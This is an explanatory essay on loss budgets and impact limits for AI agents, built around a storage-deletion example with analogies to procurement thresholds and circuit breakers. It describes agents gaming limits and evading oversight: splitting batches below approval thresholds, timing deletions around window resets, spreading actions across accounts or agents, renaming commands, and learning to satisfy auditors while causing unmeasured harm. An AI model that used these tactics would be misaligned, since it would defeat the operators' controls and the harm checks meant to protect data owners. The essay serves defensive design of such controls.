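These findings apply only partly to impact limits. SocioHack tested written plans in a simulation, not agents using tools, and its rules were text. Careful wording won't get an agent past a counter in a storage system. An agent also does not learn from a limit unless its developer trains it on the results. However, an operator who picks the prompt or model that gets the most work done creates a weaker form of the same pressure.

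An agent rewarded for results has a reason to exploit whatever a limit doesn't count. Suppose the company in the running example rewards its agent for the amount of storage it frees and limits it to 250 deletions. The agent earns the most by deleting the 250 largest volumes. If large volumes are more likely to hold live databases, the expected loss will be higher than the $25,000 that 250 random deletions would cause, even though the agent obeys the limit. Raising the penalty for a 251st deletion would not help. Side-effect penalties have similar gaps, including offsetting and the helper problem.

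### How people behave near a threshold

Officials have manipulated the value of public contracts to stay below a threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose which companies could compete for contracts below certain values but required open competition above them. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, most clearly in construction and services. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a company with hidden owners tripled.

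According to an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), the reform took place in the Czech Republic in 2006, and officials estimated the value of each contract themselves. An agent that decides how much each of its actions counts against its limit would have the same opportunity. The draft also notes that some officials may only have wanted to avoid the delay and cost of an open competition. Thresholds do not lead to evasion everywhere. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, also found bunching in Italian public works, but only where appointed rather than elected officials ran the administration.

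Bunching can also help an operator detect evasion. If an agent's batches varied in size before the operator introduced a threshold of 100 and are nearly all just under 100 afterward, the operator should find out why. The cause may be harmless, such as a tool that accepts at most 100 items. Evasion would be harder to notice if the agent split its work into batches of varying sizes.

Researchers have studied whether thresholds in stock markets can make people act sooner. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which prices swing more as the market approaches such a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*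 that some investors rush to sell before a halt because they can't sell during one.

The researchers also examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings grew as the market neared the trigger. This fits the model but does not prove that the halt caused them, because a market that has fallen nearly 7% in a day would probably be unstable anyway. China's experience is also suggestive. In January 2016 it introduced a halt at 5%, which stopped trading on two of the first four days, and soon abolished it.

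Other studies have found no such effect. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not the exchange had disclosed it. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, from the exchanges' trade body, reports that traders held back before the four US halts of March 2020. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the evidence as mixed and hard to generalize, partly because exchanges use different rules and market-wide halts are rare.

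None of these studies involved AI agents. If the effect exists among agents, it is most likely where several of them share a budget and can see how much is left. An agent that expects the budget to run out has a reason to place its orders early, including some it might later have decided against. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, one of the trading researchers, advises against setting a threshold so tight that ordinary movements reach it, and recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, a halt based on volatility weakens the pull compared with one based on price. A comparable circuit breaker for agents would respond to confirmed errors rather than to the amount of activity, though it would still need a rate limit.

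### Charging for the total

An agent can evade a threshold by splitting a large action into smaller ones if each is assessed without counting those before it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* removes this advantage by charging each action for what it adds to a running total.

The method starts with a boundary, which defines the actions that share an account, such as all of one company's deletions over a certain period. *E* is the total exposure in that account, for example the number of volumes deleted so far. A function Φ (phi) gives the total charge for any amount of exposure, with Φ(0) = 0 and larger exposures never costing less. Each action pays the difference it makes:

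charge for an action = Φ(*E* after the action) − Φ(*E* before the action)

Suppose a series of *n* actions moves the total from *E*₀ to *E*₁, then to *E*₂, and eventually to *E*ₙ. Their charges add up to:

[Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀)] + [Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁)] + … + [Φ(*E*ₙ) − Φ(*E*ₙ₋₁)]

Each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel:

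total charge = Φ(*E*ₙ) − Φ(*E*₀)

By the no-splitting theorem, dividing the same exposure into more or smaller actions does not change the sum, which depends only on the start and end totals.

Suppose the company in the running example requires approval for any batch of more than 100 volumes, and the agent sends its 2,000 deletions as 20 batches of 100. No batch exceeds the threshold, so nobody reviews any of them. If nobody stops the job, the company loses the full $200,000.

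If the rule applies to the running total instead, the first batch passes because it brings the total to exactly 100. The second would bring it to 200, so it needs approval. The agent can delete only 100 volumes without approval, at an expected loss of $10,000.

Charges work the same way. The company might make the first 100 deletions free and charge each later one its expected loss of $100:

Φ(*E*) = $100 × max(*E* − 100, 0)

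| How the agent sends 2,000 deletions | Total charge if each batch starts from zero | Total charge on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 2,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| 20 batches of 100 | $0 | $190,000 |
| 2,000 single deletions | $0 | $190,000 |

If the job runs in 20 batches and the system keeps a running total, the first batch costs nothing and each of the other 19 costs $10,000. The first three batches would cost $20,000, so a loss budget of $25,000 would stop the job partway through the fourth batch or refuse that batch entirely.

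The theorem assumes that the account is up to date before the program calculates the next action's charge, so agents that act at the same time must reserve their charges before acting. It also assumes that past actions affect the likely loss only through the recorded total and other conditions that splitting cannot reset. For example, if two volumes hold copies of the same data, deleting one costs nothing but deleting both costs $5,000. A count of deleted volumes does not distinguish this pair from any other two volumes, so the company would also have to record which copies remain.

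Charging on a running total can also lead teams to rush to act first. The theorem fixes the total charge but not how it is divided, so if several teams share the account above, the first to act gets the 100 free deletions.

### Outside the account's boundary

The theorem covers only actions within one account. According to the same paper, an operator can still avoid charges by opening new sessions, acting through related companies or other agents, or renaming an action. If each agent has its own account with 100 uncharged deletions, 20 agents can delete the whole list without a charge. An account that covers only commands called "delete" does not count a command that reformats a volume.

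Chen proposes combining all accounts under common control before calculating the charge. In an example about customer refunds, the first $100 in each account is free and each further dollar carries a charge of 50 cents. Refunds of $3,000 in one account would cost $1,450, but the same refunds spread evenly over 30 accounts would cost nothing. Chen would instead charge 50 cents on every dollar of the combined total, or $1,500, however many accounts the operator uses.

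Combining accounts works only if someone can establish which ones belong together. A company can usually do this for its own agents by controlling who may create them and recording which credentials they use. It is much harder across companies, and firms with untraceable owners, like those in the procurement study, could avoid having their accounts combined. Kurady and colleagues note that a complete record of every action does not help if the program adds up the wrong accounts.

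A wider boundary closes more gaps, but one team's cleanup can then leave another team unable to delete anything without approval.

### Overlapping time windows

If a running total never resets, the agent eventually needs approval for everything. Most limits therefore apply to actions within a set period. But if the count resets at midnight, an agent limited to 100 deletions a day can delete 100 volumes just before midnight and another 100 just after. A rolling window prevents this by counting all deletions in the previous 24 hours.

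An agent that deletes 100 volumes a day would still finish the list in 20 days. The company can add a second limit over a longer period, such as 300 deletions in any 30 days. Finishing the list without approval would then take about six months.

The longer window should exceed the time the company would take to detect the slowest kind of harm it wants to limit. For the volume that the company reads only at tax time, this means about a year. But with a window that long, a legitimate burst of work in January could leave the agent waiting for approval until the following January.

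A suitable long-term limit can be hard to find. In Mohammadi's test of a paced campaign, a flat limit of 1.5 times the accepted loss across all three budget periods together either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

### Checking again before the action takes effect

The insurer in the first example compared the losses with its limit before the figure was final. Kurady and colleagues recommend repeating the check immediately before the decision takes effect, using figures that the program recalculates from the original records. For the insurer, the repeated check would take one addition and one comparison.

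A deletion job can change in a similar way after approval. Suppose a person approves a list of 95 volumes, and an inventory update adds another 30 before the job starts. The program that deletes the volumes should compare its list with the approved one and refuse the additions. It should also count the volumes that the command will delete, rather than rely on a number from another program.

Moving a check to the end of a workflow works when there is only one figure to check. A longer workflow may have several figures that become final at different times, and some actions take effect before the workflow ends. Each of the three $90 purchases would also pass a second check, so that company needs a program that keeps the daily total.

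Recalculation also requires the original records. If an earlier program deleted irregularities it classified as unimportant, instead of marking them, a later check cannot count them. Some judgments are hard to repeat independently. If one language model wrongly classifies a discrepancy as unimportant, a similar model may make the same mistake. Keeping the records adds storage costs, and repeating the calculations causes delays.

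A person who approves an action from a summary faces the same problem. In another of the constructed insurance cases, the original application contains five facts that suggest it needs closer review. Several programs summarize it in turn, each accurately, until the underwriter sees only one of the five facts and approves the application. Someone who reviews volume deletions should see the full list of volumes and when a program last read each one, not just the agent's summary.

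### Charges for unclassified and failed actions

An operator cannot list every possible action in advance, so the accounts need a default, such as Mohammadi's rule of charging an unidentified action at the highest rate that might apply. If that is the rate for deleting a $5 million database, a $25,000 budget blocks the action even if it is harmless. Someone then has to classify each new tool before agents can use it, and a person in a hurry may choose a type whose charge is too low. The default would not correct this mistake because it applies only to unidentified actions.

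Failed commands need a charge too. A malformed command does no damage, so the accounts may record it as a safe outcome. In tests Chen reports, about 36% of one model's output was malformed. The average charge for a valid action was about $7,100, roughly five times the average loss from a destructive action. In one of Chen's scenarios, the operator gains $1,350 from a successful action and loses $500 from a failed one. The operator is then better off when commands fail, because each failure avoids the $7,100 charge.

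A fee of about $5,300 for each failed command would remove this incentive, as would a charge close to the actual loss. Overestimating losses is usually safer than underestimating them, but here it rewards unreliable software. Ranking agents by how little of their loss budgets they use would be a similar mistake, because an agent whose commands always fail uses none of its budget.

### Removing the reward for approaching a limit

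The remedies so far make evasion harder but don't change the agent's incentive to attempt it. A developer can reduce that incentive by not rewarding the agent for getting as much as possible out of its allowance. The deletion agent could earn a fixed reward for handling a list correctly, including the volumes it decides to leave alone, rather than a point for each deletion or gigabyte. Someone must then judge whether it handled the list correctly, and the agent may get less done because it earns nothing extra for speed or quantity.

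A loss budget can give teams an incentive to use it up if unused amounts expire, or if managers cut the budgets of teams that leave some unused. Liebman and Mahoney, cited in Palguta and Pertold's draft, found a similar pattern in public spending, which surges at the end of the fiscal year while the quality of purchases falls. The company should base the next budget on the loss it can accept, not on how much of the last one its agents used.

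Hiding the limit from the agent is a weaker remedy. The agent cannot plan around the limit at first, but it learns something about where the limit is each time an action is refused.

The operator can also look for harm that the limit does not count. Asking the model to check its own work isn't enough, because in SocioHack the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. Liu and colleagues recommend auditing outcomes and having independent reviewers look for ways around the rules. In the running example, a reviewer could check whether the agent tends to choose unusually large or recently used volumes. Audits take people's time and usually find a problem only after some damage. If the developer trains the agent to do well in the audits, the agent may learn to satisfy the auditors while causing harm they do not measure.
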